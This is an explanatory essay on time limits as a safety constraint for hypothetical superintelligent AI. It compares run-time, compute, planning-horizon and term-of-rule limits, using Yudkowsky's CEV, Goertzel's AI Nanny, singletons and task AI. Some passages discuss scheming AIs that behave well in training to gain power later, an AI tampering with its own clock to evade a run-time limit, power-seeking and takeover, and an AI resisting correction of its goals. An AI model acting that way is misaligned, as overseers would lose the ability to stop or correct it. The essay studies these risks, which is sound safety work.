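# Time limits on a superintelligent AI as a safety constraint

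## What a time limit on an AI could mean

A time limit on an AI is a safety measure that restricts how long the system thinks, acts or holds power, in the hope that less time will also mean less influence on the future. The idea comes up mostly in discussions of superintelligent AI, which is still hypothetical. People might want to consult such a system, or even put it in charge of something, without being permanently under its control.

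A country's parliament might give a superintelligent AI one hour to settle a decades-old dispute between two regions over the water of a shared river. The AI works through the hydrology, the old treaties and the census, and produces a plan of dams and quotas. At the end of the hour, an official cuts the power. In a mild version, parliament only wants advice and votes on the plan afterwards. In a stronger version, it has already passed a law that makes the plan binding.

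Parliament's one-hour limit applies only to how long the program runs. It doesn't restrict how many machines can work on the problem during that hour, or specify whether the plan should look to the next harvest or the next century. The AI's influence would also last longer than an hour, because the dams will stand for decades whatever the official does to the power supply.

### Some basic terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in almost every area, from scientific invention to wisdom and dealing with others. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does. He left open what a superintelligence would consist of, so it could be a single computer or a network of computers. A network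 would be harder to shut down at the time limit, because stopping one program may leave the rest running.

For the purposes of time limits, an AI has a *goal* when it uses a model of the world to choose actions for their expected outcomes. Joseph Carlsmith (2021) calls this agentic planning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He counts game-playing programs such as AlphaGo as planners, but not thermostats. An AI's goal doesn't have to be written in its code or concern the distant future.

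AI systems often acquire goals through *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training in which a program acts, receives a number called the *reward*, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Designers choose the reward but don't directly choose the goal, which can cover a different period of time. *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power afterwards, gives the example of a program that earns reward for gold coins within a ten-minute window. The program might learn to maximise coins over those ten minutes or over all time. Both goals can earn the same reward in training.

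An *episode* is a bounded stretch of activity over which rewards add up, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Carlsmith points out that the word can mean either the unit designers naturally call an episode or the span of time within which consequences must fall for training to actually penalise a system for neglecting them. If training runs from January to July, that span cannot exceed six months, because later events cannot affect the training. It may well be shorter, but we can't tell by how much from what the designers call an episode.

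Dividing an AI's training into episodes does not necessarily produce a system that looks only one episode ahead. *Scheming AIs* illustrates this with a dilemma in which each day counts as one episode. Each day, an agent can take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. An agent that seeks reward only for its own day should take the 1 unit. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues that the paper describes, simple agents learned to do this under one standard training algorithm. Under another, Q-learning, they sometimes learned to give, even though the algorithm ignores reward from future episodes.

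The last term is the *discount factor*, usually written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of a reward with each further step into the future. The quantity that the agent tries to make large is then

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0 only the next reward counts. With γ = 0.99 and a constant reward of 1, the endless sum comes to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the whole future weighs about as much as a hundred undiscounted steps. Steps are not seconds, though. If the agent takes one step per second, a hundred steps pass in under two minutes; if a step is a year, they take a century. A discount factor tells an outsider very little until the outsider also knows the length of a step.

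Discounting also reduces the weight of future rewards gradually, without ever bringing it to zero. At γ = 0.99, a reward five hundred steps away keeps a little over half a per cent of its weight, so an agent would still prefer a reward at that distance to an immediate one two hundred times smaller.

### Four different limits

A **run-time limit** caps how long an AI process may run, measured in clock time. Parliament's one-hour limit is an example. The limit needs a clock that the AI cannot tamper with, because an AI might find ways to stop and start its own internal clock, a suggestion Carlsmith credits to Carl Shulman. It also needs a rule about restarts, since a cap of one hour per run does not limit the total time across runs.

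A **compute limit** caps the total number of operations an AI may perform across all its machines, but not how long it may take. A machine that does 10¹⁸ operations per second would reach a limit of 10¹⁸ operations in one second. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which Bostrom put at 1.5 trillion operations per second, would have needed nearly eight days. On the lower of his two estimates for the human brain, 10¹⁴ operations per second, the same limit equals a bit under three hours of one person's thought. A run-time limit, by contrast, does not cap computation, because enough fast machines can do more computation in an hour than one machine does in years.

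An AI with a short **planning horizon** counts only near-term outcomes when it chooses an action. Researchers call such an AI *myopic*, and they also use the word for training that gives no credit for later consequences. A myopic AI can still run indefinitely. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) specifies an agent that acts for an infinite number of steps but plans only N steps ahead at each one.

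Engineers often use "planning horizon" to mean how far ahead a program searches, but a program that searches only a short distance can still take the distant future into account. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a paper on keeping learning systems out of unsafe states, describes a planner that simulates a few steps and then adds an estimate of the long-term value of the position it has reached. The paper compares searches of one, five and nine steps in one simulated environment. Five steps did much better than one, while five and nine ended at the same performance. A chess program that looks three moves ahead and scores each position by its chance of eventual victory works the same way. With a shorter search it would play worse, but it would still choose moves by their effect on its chance of winning.

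Limiting how much an AI thinks is different from limiting how far ahead it plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a survey of safety methods for very capable AI, assesses the two separately. Restricting how much optimisation a system does while in use would weaken all its planning and execution, and the survey does not expect the added safety to justify that loss. Myopic training, which limits how far ahead a system plans, preserves short-term performance, but a naive version could produce systems that cannot plan for the long term at all, and many users will want long-term planning.

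A short **term of rule** restricts how long an AI holds power over collective decisions. In the binding version of the river case, the term is one hour, provided that the AI has not used the hour to extend it. Some proposals make a brief term central to the design, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which a first AI works out what should replace it. An AI's authority need not depend on how long it runs. It may run for years as a clerk with no authority, or hold high office while running for only one minute a year.

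Each arrangement in this table satisfies a single limit and breaks the other three.

| Arrangement | Run time | Compute | Planning horizon | Term of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every January, for a century, a fresh copy takes one minute on a whole data centre to set the year's water quotas | one minute per run | no cap | a century | a century |
| One slow computer governs the river for ten years on a small budget of operations | ten years | small, fixed budget | a century | ten years |
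| A controller on a data centre sets the sluices day and night, with an eye only to the next day's water | thirty years | no cap | one day | thirty years |
| An AI on a data centre studies the river for thirty years and holds authority over it for one hour | thirty years | no cap | a century | one hour |

The January copies are the strangest of these because they govern a river for a hundred years but run for only an hour and forty minutes in total.

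### How long the effects last

None of the four limits directly controls how long the AI's effects last. A *lasting effect* is a change in the world that remains after the process that caused it has stopped. *Lock-in* is the extreme form, in which a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes very hard to change for a very long time.

How long an effect lasts usually depends on things outside the AI. A concrete structure lasts because the material is durable. A quota lasts if repealing it takes a two-thirds vote in parliament, and longer if farmers have bought land and planted orchards in reliance on it. A one-hour run could therefore produce either a plan that parliament rejects the following spring or a reservoir that submerges a town.

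Even an AI whose planning horizon excludes the next century can shape it. The horizon only limits which effects the AI weighs, and its actions can have others. Suppose the controller with the one-day horizon pumps groundwater during a dry summer until the ground compacts and can no longer hold as much water. The region permanently loses storage, which the controller did not plan but gave no weight against tomorrow's supply.

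*MONA* (2025) presents a method of myopic training meant to stop agents from exploiting flaws in their reward over many steps. It acknowledges that an agent that looks M steps ahead can still carry out a longer exploit "by accident", if the set-up happens to pay off within M steps. *MONA* calls this highly unlikely in the real world without explicit planning, which seems fair for elaborate exploits. But the groundwater case doesn't depend on such a coincidence, because the harmful action is simply the easiest way to get tomorrow's water, and short-sighted people have often done the same thing.

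The opposite mismatch is also possible. An AI might plan for a hundred years but fail within a week because a flood destroyed a dam.

### Thinking, acting and advising

An AI's thinking is computation that changes little outside the machine, while its actions are outputs that change the world, such as running a motor, making a bank transfer or giving an order that officials obey. A run-time limit normally covers both, but a parliament could set separate limits, such as a year to think and a minute to operate sluices. It is unclear whether this would be safer than allowing an hour for everything, because the AI would have very little time to improvise but much more time to prepare.

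If the AI's only output is advice, people decide whether to act on it. Parliament can spend five years considering a plan that took an hour to write, show it to engineers, put the same question to a different system, or reject the plan. The time limit then has a purpose that it lacks in the binding version, because once the AI is off, it cannot answer objections, flatter doubters or revise the plan in response to the debate.

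Advice can still serve a goal. Carlsmith allows that a system that can only answer questions may count as an agent. He excludes a system that only generates plans, such as one that continues a text announcing an excellent business plan, unless it chooses its words to promote some objective. So two advisers might give members of parliament the same scheme of dams, one because that text best answers the question, and the other because adopting the scheme would bring about something it was built or trained to pursue.

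The adviser's lack of formal power also doesn't shorten the life of a plan that people adopt. If the members cannot follow the reasoning and vote yes anyway, the vote adds delay but little scrutiny, and the dams get built as they would have under the binding law.

### Why a time limit might help, and why it might not

A time limit gives an AI less opportunity to gain power that people did not mean to give it, because most ways of doing so take time. If the AI also cares only about outcomes over a short span, it has less motive to seek that power. *Scheming AIs* gives the example of a takeover that could not happen for at least six months, which offers nothing to a system that cares only about reward within a shorter episode. A short limit also makes oversight easier. A team can prepare for one hour of operation, staff it fully and spend months reviewing the record afterwards, but no team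 can keep up that standard for thirty years. Most importantly, if the shutdown switch works, the AI stops at the limit however it has behaved, so overseers do not have to judge years later whether it has become dangerous or persuade it to stop.

However, an AI's actions can have effects that last long after it is switched off. A person can sign a treaty in a second or burn the only copy of a land register in a minute. Carlsmith thinks short horizons might well help, but adds that an extremely capable system can do a lot of harm even in a short time, and that the span "short enough to be safe" changes as more becomes possible within it. Some tasks also require lasting effects. Parliament wanted the quarrel over the river to end, so a settlement that lapsed when the AI was switched off would have been useless. If the AI does what parliament asked, the effects of its hour of work will last for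 decades, and a bad settlement may be just as durable as a good one.

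## Plans for brief and for lasting rule by a superintelligent AI

If a parliament can give a superintelligent AI one hour to settle a quarrel over a river, people could in principle give one a short time to settle something much larger, such as who or what should run the world afterwards. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004), proposes roughly this. Yudkowsky asked what a superintelligence should do if engineers had already solved the problem he considered hardest, designing the framework for its goal so that the machine doesn't automatically wipe out humanity.

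Yudkowsky's answer rests on a difference between what people decide and what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred would pick B if he knew the facts. *Coherent extrapolated volition* applies this idea to everyone alive. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and it would act only where the answers largely agree. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, the AI would hand the problem to a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

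### A process that writes its own successor

A *dynamic*, in Yudkowsky's vocabulary, is the procedure that turns facts about people into a reading of their volition. The programmers write the **initial dynamic** to find out what people would want in its place, which might be a better procedure of the same sort, a different superintelligence, a constitution, a way of passing laws, or no AI at all. The programmers therefore need only write a system good enough to answer this one very hard question. They can tinker with it for years and leave its remaining flaws for the successor to fix.

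This plan includes only one of the four limits, a short term of rule, and it sets no end date. The initial dynamic ends when it has an answer, which might take an hour or a decade, and it can use as much hardware as it needs. Its planning horizon is very long, because Yudkowsky wants it to search for things that people would regret long afterwards.

Yudkowsky admits that he at first confused this with a world in which humanity's extrapolated volition keeps running in the background. He calls that world a "Nice Place to Live" and sketches some rules for it. They would be more like laws of nature than statutes, and few enough for people to learn them all and predict what would happen. He liked the idea, but he kept such rules out of the initial dynamic because they were guesses, they complicated the design, and some would be hard to remove once in place.

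One example comes from his own draft, which tied the AI's influence to how broadly people agreed, so that opposing groups would get a sort of compromise. He then noticed that anyone who wanted to abolish the compromise rule would have to compromise on how to abolish it, which could leave everyone stuck with the programmers' first attempt. He objects on similar grounds to an AI that simply gives each person what that person would want. A collective process can later decide to leave everything to individuals, but separate individual processes have no way to revise the rules for how they interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. In general, he advises that an initial dynamic should not start by taking steps that can't be reversed.

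Even so, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to stay for a time. When a correspondent asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead of accepting an alien gift, he replied that the best solution he could imagine was to live inside the extrapolated volition for a while, "not forever, but to give humanity a breathing space to grow up". He expected it to provide emergency first aid and otherwise leave humanity's work to humanity. Direct votes would take over once people were wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. This longer rule has no set end date either. It ends when people have matured, which the AI's own model of them apparently determines.

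### An off switch but no steering wheel

The initial dynamic might work as designed and still produce something terrible, so the programmers could check the predicted outcome before they let the AI act. Yudkowsky worries about that precaution too, because even a very good future would contain something that horrifies people now. He imagines Americans of 1800 inspecting the America of 2000. He thinks most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might start to doubt abolition itself if it led there, so people like them might have vetoed that future if they could.

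Yudkowsky's tentative solution is a **Last Judge**, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who looks at the outcome and returns a single bit, yes or no. The judge can stop the AI but can't tell it what to do. In his view, programmers who adjust a running system until they like the result have taken over the world, but those who switch it off before launch leave humanity no worse off than before. He would allow them about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits, and he thinks they should be extremely reluctant to go that far.

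Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment to which Yudkowsky contributed, later returned to the problem in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. The page gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence. If they look at the result, they may be so horrified by the lack of glorious deaths in battle that they override it. If they refuse on principle to look, a bug may turn their world into paperclips. One suggestion is to put the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the judge answers 0, so that the programmers learn only that the answer was no.

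Another suggestion replaces the human judge with a second extrapolation, of only the people who contributed to the project. It could approve or reject, but not edit, what the AI had worked out for humanity as a whole. After a rejection, the AI would try again without the parts of people's extrapolated wills that would ignore everyone else if they had the power to, and it would shut down if the second result was also rejected.

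All these checks come before the AI acts, whereas a time limit ends its activity. Parliament's official cuts the power after an hour's work, whatever the AI has done by then, but the Last Judge can act only before the AI has done anything. Yudkowsky thought that at some point the AI must be irrevocably in motion, with no further special role for the programmers.

Another correspondent worried that a majority of extrapolated volitions might coerce a minority. Yudkowsky refused to write a list of rights into the initial dynamic because if he wrote ten, he would get at least three wrong. But he guessed that the successor would have a Bill of Rights, and that it might bind every later system humankind votes for, forever, even if people changed their minds. In that case, the human wishes that shaped the process at its start would still govern the far future.

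Yudkowsky was guessing at what the process might choose, not describing a feature of his design. Still, he wanted a brief process, and he says plainly that it can determine a long one. A permanent Bill of Rights also fits poorly with his warning about one-way steps. Presumably he would answer that programmers must not take such a step but a better-informed humanity may. That answer is only as good as the extrapolation, and he concedes that different satisfactory starting definitions might lead to different final systems, each the best by its own standard. In that case the programmers would have shaped the Bill of Rights before the AI ran.

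### A nanny for two hundred years

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2011) wrote that Yudkowsky's plans required astounding breakthroughs, while dangerous technologies required only moderate ones. He feared that small groups would be able to do more and more damage with less and less money and skill, and he doubted that governments could keep up. So he suggested first building a less ambitious machine to delay the *Singularity*, the hypothetical point at which AI begins to improve itself far beyond human understanding, until people knew how to make it go well.

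The **AI Nanny** would be mildly superhuman, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. Its programmers would give it the goals to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of things like food and housing, and to prevent any technology that threatened its other goals. They would also give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to stay open to the suggestion that it had misread its instructions. It would also have to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

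Because the Nanny's successor would be another AI, the world would not return to unaided human government even if the Nanny gave up power on time. Goertzel also calls 200 a somewhat arbitrary number, and if nobody had solved the hard problems by then, he would consider launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. Yet he accepts that if people learned how to build a safe successor after twenty years, they would have to wait 180 more, although a mandate to leave "within 200 years" seems to allow an early exit.

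Steve Omohundro argues that AI systems will tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replies that this applies to systems competing with rough equals, and that the Nanny would have none. One of its goals would be to prevent rivals from emerging for 200 years. The lack of rivals may remove one reason for the Nanny to seize more power, but it also seems to leave no one who could enforce the hand-over. The Nanny would hand over power on schedule only if its goals stayed intact for two centuries and it kept interpreting them as its builders did.

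According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that building a safe Nanny requires solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly superintelligence. Goertzel had already dismissed the idea that the Nanny would be the harder of the two projects. That doesn't answer their objection, because a somewhat easier project can still involve most of the same problems, and making sure the Nanny leaves after 200 years looks like one of them.

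Goertzel concedes that the plan is not reversible. He considers the possibility that someone notices a fatal flaw in the whole approach shortly after launch, when it is too late to undo it, and his entire answer is "Oops." The following year, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) described the Nanny as a way either to delay the Singularity or to forestall it eternally. The same machine could therefore rule temporarily or permanently, depending on whether its builders include an end date.

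### Singletons

A world under the AI Nanny would be a **singleton**. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its territory. A superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic or a dictatorship could be one. Bostrom also counts a moral code if its followers favour one another and can detect and punish people who break it, so that everyone else eventually finds it worthwhile to join.

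Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he sees advantages in a good one. It could prevent arms races, or a scramble for space that burns up resources everyone might have shared. The danger is that a bad one would lack the outside checks that a country faces. When a country adopts a ruinous policy, its people can emigrate, other countries can overtake or invade it, and their success gives reformers an example to follow. If a singleton's surveillance and mind control were good enough to suppress challenges from within too, Bostrom thinks it might be perpetually stable.

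His moral code is an interesting case for brief rule because it has no ruler. An AI could in principle spend a short time designing such a code, or a self-enforcing constitution, and then stop. People would be free of the AI but still subject to an order that nobody could challenge from outside.

### One task at a time

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a **task-directed AI** as a system that carries out a series of human orders, each achievable with a bounded amount of effort and resources. Such a system does not rule, even briefly. Its opposite is a *Sovereign*, which pursues long-term goals on its own authority.

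A safe task AI may be easier to build than a safe Sovereign. It can ask its users what they meant, even partway through the job, and it needs only enough power to do that job. Its designers have to explain, for example, what counts as curing cancer without killing the patients, but not everything that people value. According to Arbital, this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

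People would do the long-range planning themselves. In the discussion attached to the article, one contributor says that humans would be responsible for forecasts a million years ahead, and the AI would just carry out the short-term goals they select. Another replies that involving humans in every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical, especially once they needed AI systems to help them decide. The humans might also abuse their position. The builders of a Sovereign face that temptation mainly during development, but the users of a task AI face it every time they give an order.

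Most tasks, even curing cancer, would leave the world just as exposed to the next, more dangerous AI. Arbital therefore discusses whether a limited AI could do one thing that changes the whole situation, which it calls a *pivotal act*. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later.

In one example, an AI that is barred from modeling human minds in any detail still builds a device for scanning brains. Its users upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives them decades or centuries to work on AI safety before the rest of the world has changed much. In another example, the AI prevents anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence, ideally only for a time. People choose a bounded task like these because its consequences have no set limit.

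Switching the AI off after its pivotal act would be natural, but Arbital says only that tasks come to an end. Whether the AI could safely stop depends a good deal on the act. It can build a brain scanner once and be finished. Preventing every hostile superintelligence looks more like ongoing police work, and if the AI stops, somebody else has to take over or the protection lapses. Arbital's scheme leaves coherent extrapolated volition for a second AI, as a goal that people might agree on, and the task AI gives them time to get it right.

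A plan for one decisive act can also do harm before anyone carries it out. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that many parties reaching a decisive outcome together would be safer than a single laboratory planning to reach it alone, because the plan would change how laboratories and militaries treat one another. A rival that expects to lose everything once the plan begins has a strong reason to act first, and limiting the AI to a few hours would do little to change that.

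### The plans side by side

The table separates Yudkowsky's two uses of extrapolated volition, since they differ in almost every column.

| Plan | How long the AI thinks | How long it rules | What outlasts it | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated volition as an initial dynamic | until it has chosen a successor | until the successor takes over | the successor, perhaps with a permanent Bill of Rights | the Last Judge before launch; later, only people whom the successor empowers |
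| Extrapolated volition as a Nice Place to Live | throughout its rule | a "breathing space" of no fixed length | a more mature humanity, if all goes well | people's extrapolated wishes, and later their direct votes |
| AI Nanny | throughout its rule | up to 200 years, possibly renewed | a more intelligent AI in control of the world | mainly the Nanny, if critics persuade it that it has misread its goals |
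| Superintelligent singleton | indefinitely | perhaps forever | it may never end | nobody outside; people inside only if it lets them |
| Task AI with one pivotal act | as long as the task takes | it has no authority of its own | the results of the act | its users during the task; afterwards it depends on the act |

### Who corrects an AI that has stopped?

People who can always ask a wiser machine may stop working out answers for themselves. Yudkowsky was worried enough about this to want an AI that would help without arguing with people or even showing them its reasoning. He feared that humanity might otherwise consult its extrapolated volition one day and find that it had no other way left to reach answers. An AI that rules only briefly has less time to make people dependent in this way.

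An AI that rules briefly has less time to make itself indispensable. After 150 years of the AI Nanny, nobody alive would remember another form of government, and few people would know how to run the hospitals or the food supply without it. If its interpretation of its goals had drifted by then, people would be much less able to resist it than their ancestors were in the first week.

However, an AI that has stopped cannot correct its own mistakes. Suppose the plan for the river rests on a rainfall estimate that is too high. By the thirtieth year, the reservoirs are half empty and farmers are fighting over quotas that the river can't meet. Perhaps only the AI fully understood how the quotas fitted together. If it had still been running, it could have noticed the error after a few dry seasons and adjusted the quotas.

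Yudkowsky's plan relies heavily on this kind of correction. He claims that extrapolated volition has a built-in escape hatch, because the system changes its rules or shuts down if people object or it predicts that they will object later. That works while the system is running, but once it has written a constitution and stopped running, people have an escape hatch only if the constitution includes one.

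People could switch the old AI back on and ask it what went wrong. If the problem was a bad rainfall estimate, this may well be the best option, and they needn't give the AI any authority. But if they have to consult it every time something breaks, and can't judge its answers, the AI is in effect ruling again.

The case for keeping the AI in power also assumes that it would recognise its mistake. That is plausible for a mistake about rainfall but much less so for a mistake in the AI's goals, because judged by those goals nothing has gone wrong. Goertzel's Nanny would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals. Its critics could appeal only to its instruction to be open-minded, which Goertzel admits it might also misread. Such an AI would protect the error throughout its two centuries in power, and people would be better off if it had stopped after an hour.

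I would therefore expect continued rule to help most with errors of fact, and early shutdown to help most with errors of purpose.

Either way, much depends on whether people can undo what the AI leaves behind. If parliament can amend the quotas by an ordinary vote, it loses little when the AI stops, because members can correct the quotas themselves, though more slowly and less well. Nobody can revise a permanent Bill of Rights after the AI stops, because people are not allowed to change it. Yudkowsky might accept that for a ban on atrocities. But he expected at least three errors in ten from himself, and even a far wiser author who made one in a hundred would leave that error in force for as long as the system lasted.

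A possible compromise is to leave behind a smaller AI whose only job is to find and repair errors in the settlement. But some people will profit from those errors, and the AI would need power over these people to make repairs they oppose. It would need that power for as long as the settlement stood, which would be lasting rule. Without that power, it could only advise people, who would have to decide whether to believe it.

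## How much an AI could do before a deadline, and how long the results could last

An hour seems far too short to settle the river dispute because people imagine one expert working for an hour. But a program can run as many copies at once, and each copy may think faster than a person. As an illustration, suppose parliament's AI runs as 10,000 copies, each working 50 times as fast as a human expert. In one hour they do

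10,000 × 50 × 1 hour = 500,000 person-hours

of work. At 2,000 hours to the working year, that is 250 years. These inputs are round numbers rather than measurements. They also assume that every copy is as good as an expert and that no copy repeats another's work.

However, each copy gets only 50 hours to think, a little over a working week, and the 250 years is the total across all copies. The hour is therefore more like a week-long conference of 10,000 experts than one scholar working for several lifetimes. Such a conference could read every old treaty and check every farm's water use. It would do worse on problems where each step depends on the one before. If a chain of reasoning would take one person three working years, or 6,000 hours, an AI at this speed would need 120 hours, however many copies it has.

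The table gives the computation for several versions of the hour, using Bostrom's lower estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second for a human brain.

| What runs for one hour | Total work | Longest chain of thought | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy at human speed | 1 person-hour | 1 hour | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| One copy at 50 times human speed | 50 person-hours | 50 hours | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10,000 copies at human speed | 10,000 person-hours | 1 hour | 3.6 × 10²¹ |
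| 10,000 copies at 50 times human speed | 500,000 person-hours | 50 hours | 1.8 × 10²³ |

All of them satisfy a one-hour run-time limit, but some could exceed a compute limit. Suppose parliament caps the AI at 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, enough for 1,000 person-hours of work on this estimate. A single fast copy running for the whole hour would use a twentieth of those operations. Ten thousand fast copies would use all of them in about seven seconds. Under that cap, extra copies let the AI finish sooner but don't raise the maximum amount of work it can do.

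A compute limit still restricts only how many operations an AI can run, not how much it can achieve with them. If engineers make the same reasoning take a tenth of the computation, the same limit allows ten times as much reasoning.

Neither limit covers work done before the clock starts. A chess grandmaster can play well in a one-minute game because of years of practice, and training does something similar for an AI. Training can occupy a data centre for months, and the AI can use the results from its first second. Its engineers could also have an earlier run draft a hundred settlements, then give the AI those drafts to read. Parliament could count training towards the cap, but if training took much more computation than the hour-long run, a cap large enough to cover both would let anyone reusing a trained system run it for many extra hours.

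### Thinking between signals

A faster AI can also do more with the little information that people let it have. In Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), people on an Earth with an average IQ of 140 see stars suddenly grow brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256, one star every 1.005 seconds. The pattern of bright and dim looks like a binary message, and people devote almost all of Earth's brainpower to analysing it.

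At that rate, about 3,600 bits arrive in an hour, as much as a short paragraph of text, but a whole planet has time to think about each one. According to the summary on LessWrong's wiki, a huge team that studied such a transmission bit by bit could deduce principles on the order of Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture. According to the abstract of Rational Animations' *That Alien Message* (2024), an animated version, humanity reading these slowly arriving bits illustrates the advantages a superintelligence could have even under tight constraints.

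An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could do more than eight hours' worth of human thinking while an official spends ten minutes reading a page. It could use that time to reconsider everything the official has said so far.

The story illustrates this vividly but gives no reason to think that every message contains so much. Careful thought can extract more from a record than most people would, but it can't recover a fact that left no trace there. If nobody has measured how fast silt builds up in the valley, the AI can only estimate the rate from other rivers, and its estimate may be badly wrong.

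### What current systems get done

The best-known measure of how much AI systems can do on their own is the time horizon, which is easily misread as the time a system spends working. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a human expert and reports the task length at which it predicts a given success rate. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the system itself may take ten minutes or all night.

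To find the number, METR has people do the tasks and times them. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the evaluators run each model about eight times on each task and then fit a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. Such a curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the result is one half. If β were 1, the system would succeed on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as h, and on only 20% of tasks four times as long.

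METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows how much longer the true horizon is.

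At 50 times human speed, such a system could attempt a task that takes a person 16 hours in about 19 minutes, so a one-hour run-time limit would not restrict it to tasks that take people an hour. The time horizon also doesn't measure what thousands of copies could do together. Because it is based mostly on software tasks, it is weak evidence about physical systems such as rivers or political institutions such as parliaments.

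A large job from 2026 gives a better idea of what copies add. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using an AI to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language into another. The original had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. Over 11 days, Sumner ran about 50 workflows, which are repeating loops of writing, reviewing and fixing, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at once. Two other copies reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. The job cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices for outside customers, and Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

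Sumner has a stake in his estimate because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. Some outside evidence suggests that the translation works. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 files from the new code in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the translation was running on millions of devices.

By Sumner's figures, most of the time saved came from running many copies around the clock rather than from the speed of each copy. Three engineers work about 6,000 hours in a year, while 64 copies running day and night for 11 days work nearly 17,000. If all the copies ran throughout, the average copy worked at about a third of an engineer's pace, partly because so many copies were checking each other.

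According to his log, the copies added nearly 800,000 lines on 4 May, the first day of commits, but none of the code worked yet. Making it work took the other ten days. After the team removed circular dependencies between parts of the program, about 16,000 errors still kept it from compiling. Copies overwrote one another's work. One slow search could freeze the disk for minutes, and the machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times. The finished version introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed.

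If someone had cut the power after the first hour, Sumner would have had tens of thousands of lines of useless code. A deadline can therefore prevent a job as well as shorten it. This job also suited an AI, because Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks that the copies could use to find their mistakes. An AI couldn't use a test suite to check whether two regions will keep to a water settlement.

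### What happens in the six hours

Even if an AI gets little done before its deadline, what it starts could last a very long time. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives an extreme example. To help explain why nobody has seen aliens, it works out how easily a civilisation could send machines to every galaxy it could reach. It assumes technologies that don't exist yet, including AI and self-copying machines, but nothing that conflicts with known physics.

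Their main design starts with a *replicator* that weighs 30 grams and builds copies of itself from whatever rock it lands on. It carries a rocket to slow down when it arrives. In their fusion-powered case, it travels at 80% of the speed of light and needs about 13,600 kilograms at launch to bring 30 grams to a stop, which they round up to 15 tons. At that speed, probes can reach 762 million galaxies. They send two to each galaxy in case one hits a speck of dust, for a total of about 1.52 billion probes.

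Each probe needs 8.99 × 10²⁰ joules of energy, so the launch needs about 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules in total. The sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that collectors around the sun turn a third of this into useful power and that the launchers are half efficient:

1.37 × 10³⁰ J ÷ (3.8 × 10²⁶ W × ⅓ × ½) ≈ 21,600 seconds = 6 hours

So the six hours are the time it takes to collect the energy for the launch. They don't include the time to build the collectors or make the journey.

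Machines would take the planet Mercury apart to build the collectors. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to mine material and throw it into space, where factories would turn it into more collectors. Each batch would take five years to process and move into orbit. Because every batch adds power for the next, the work starts slowly and then speeds up sharply, with most of Mercury taken apart in the last four years. The whole job would take 31 years and 85 days, more than 45,000 times as long as the launch. The probes would then fly for up to billions of years.

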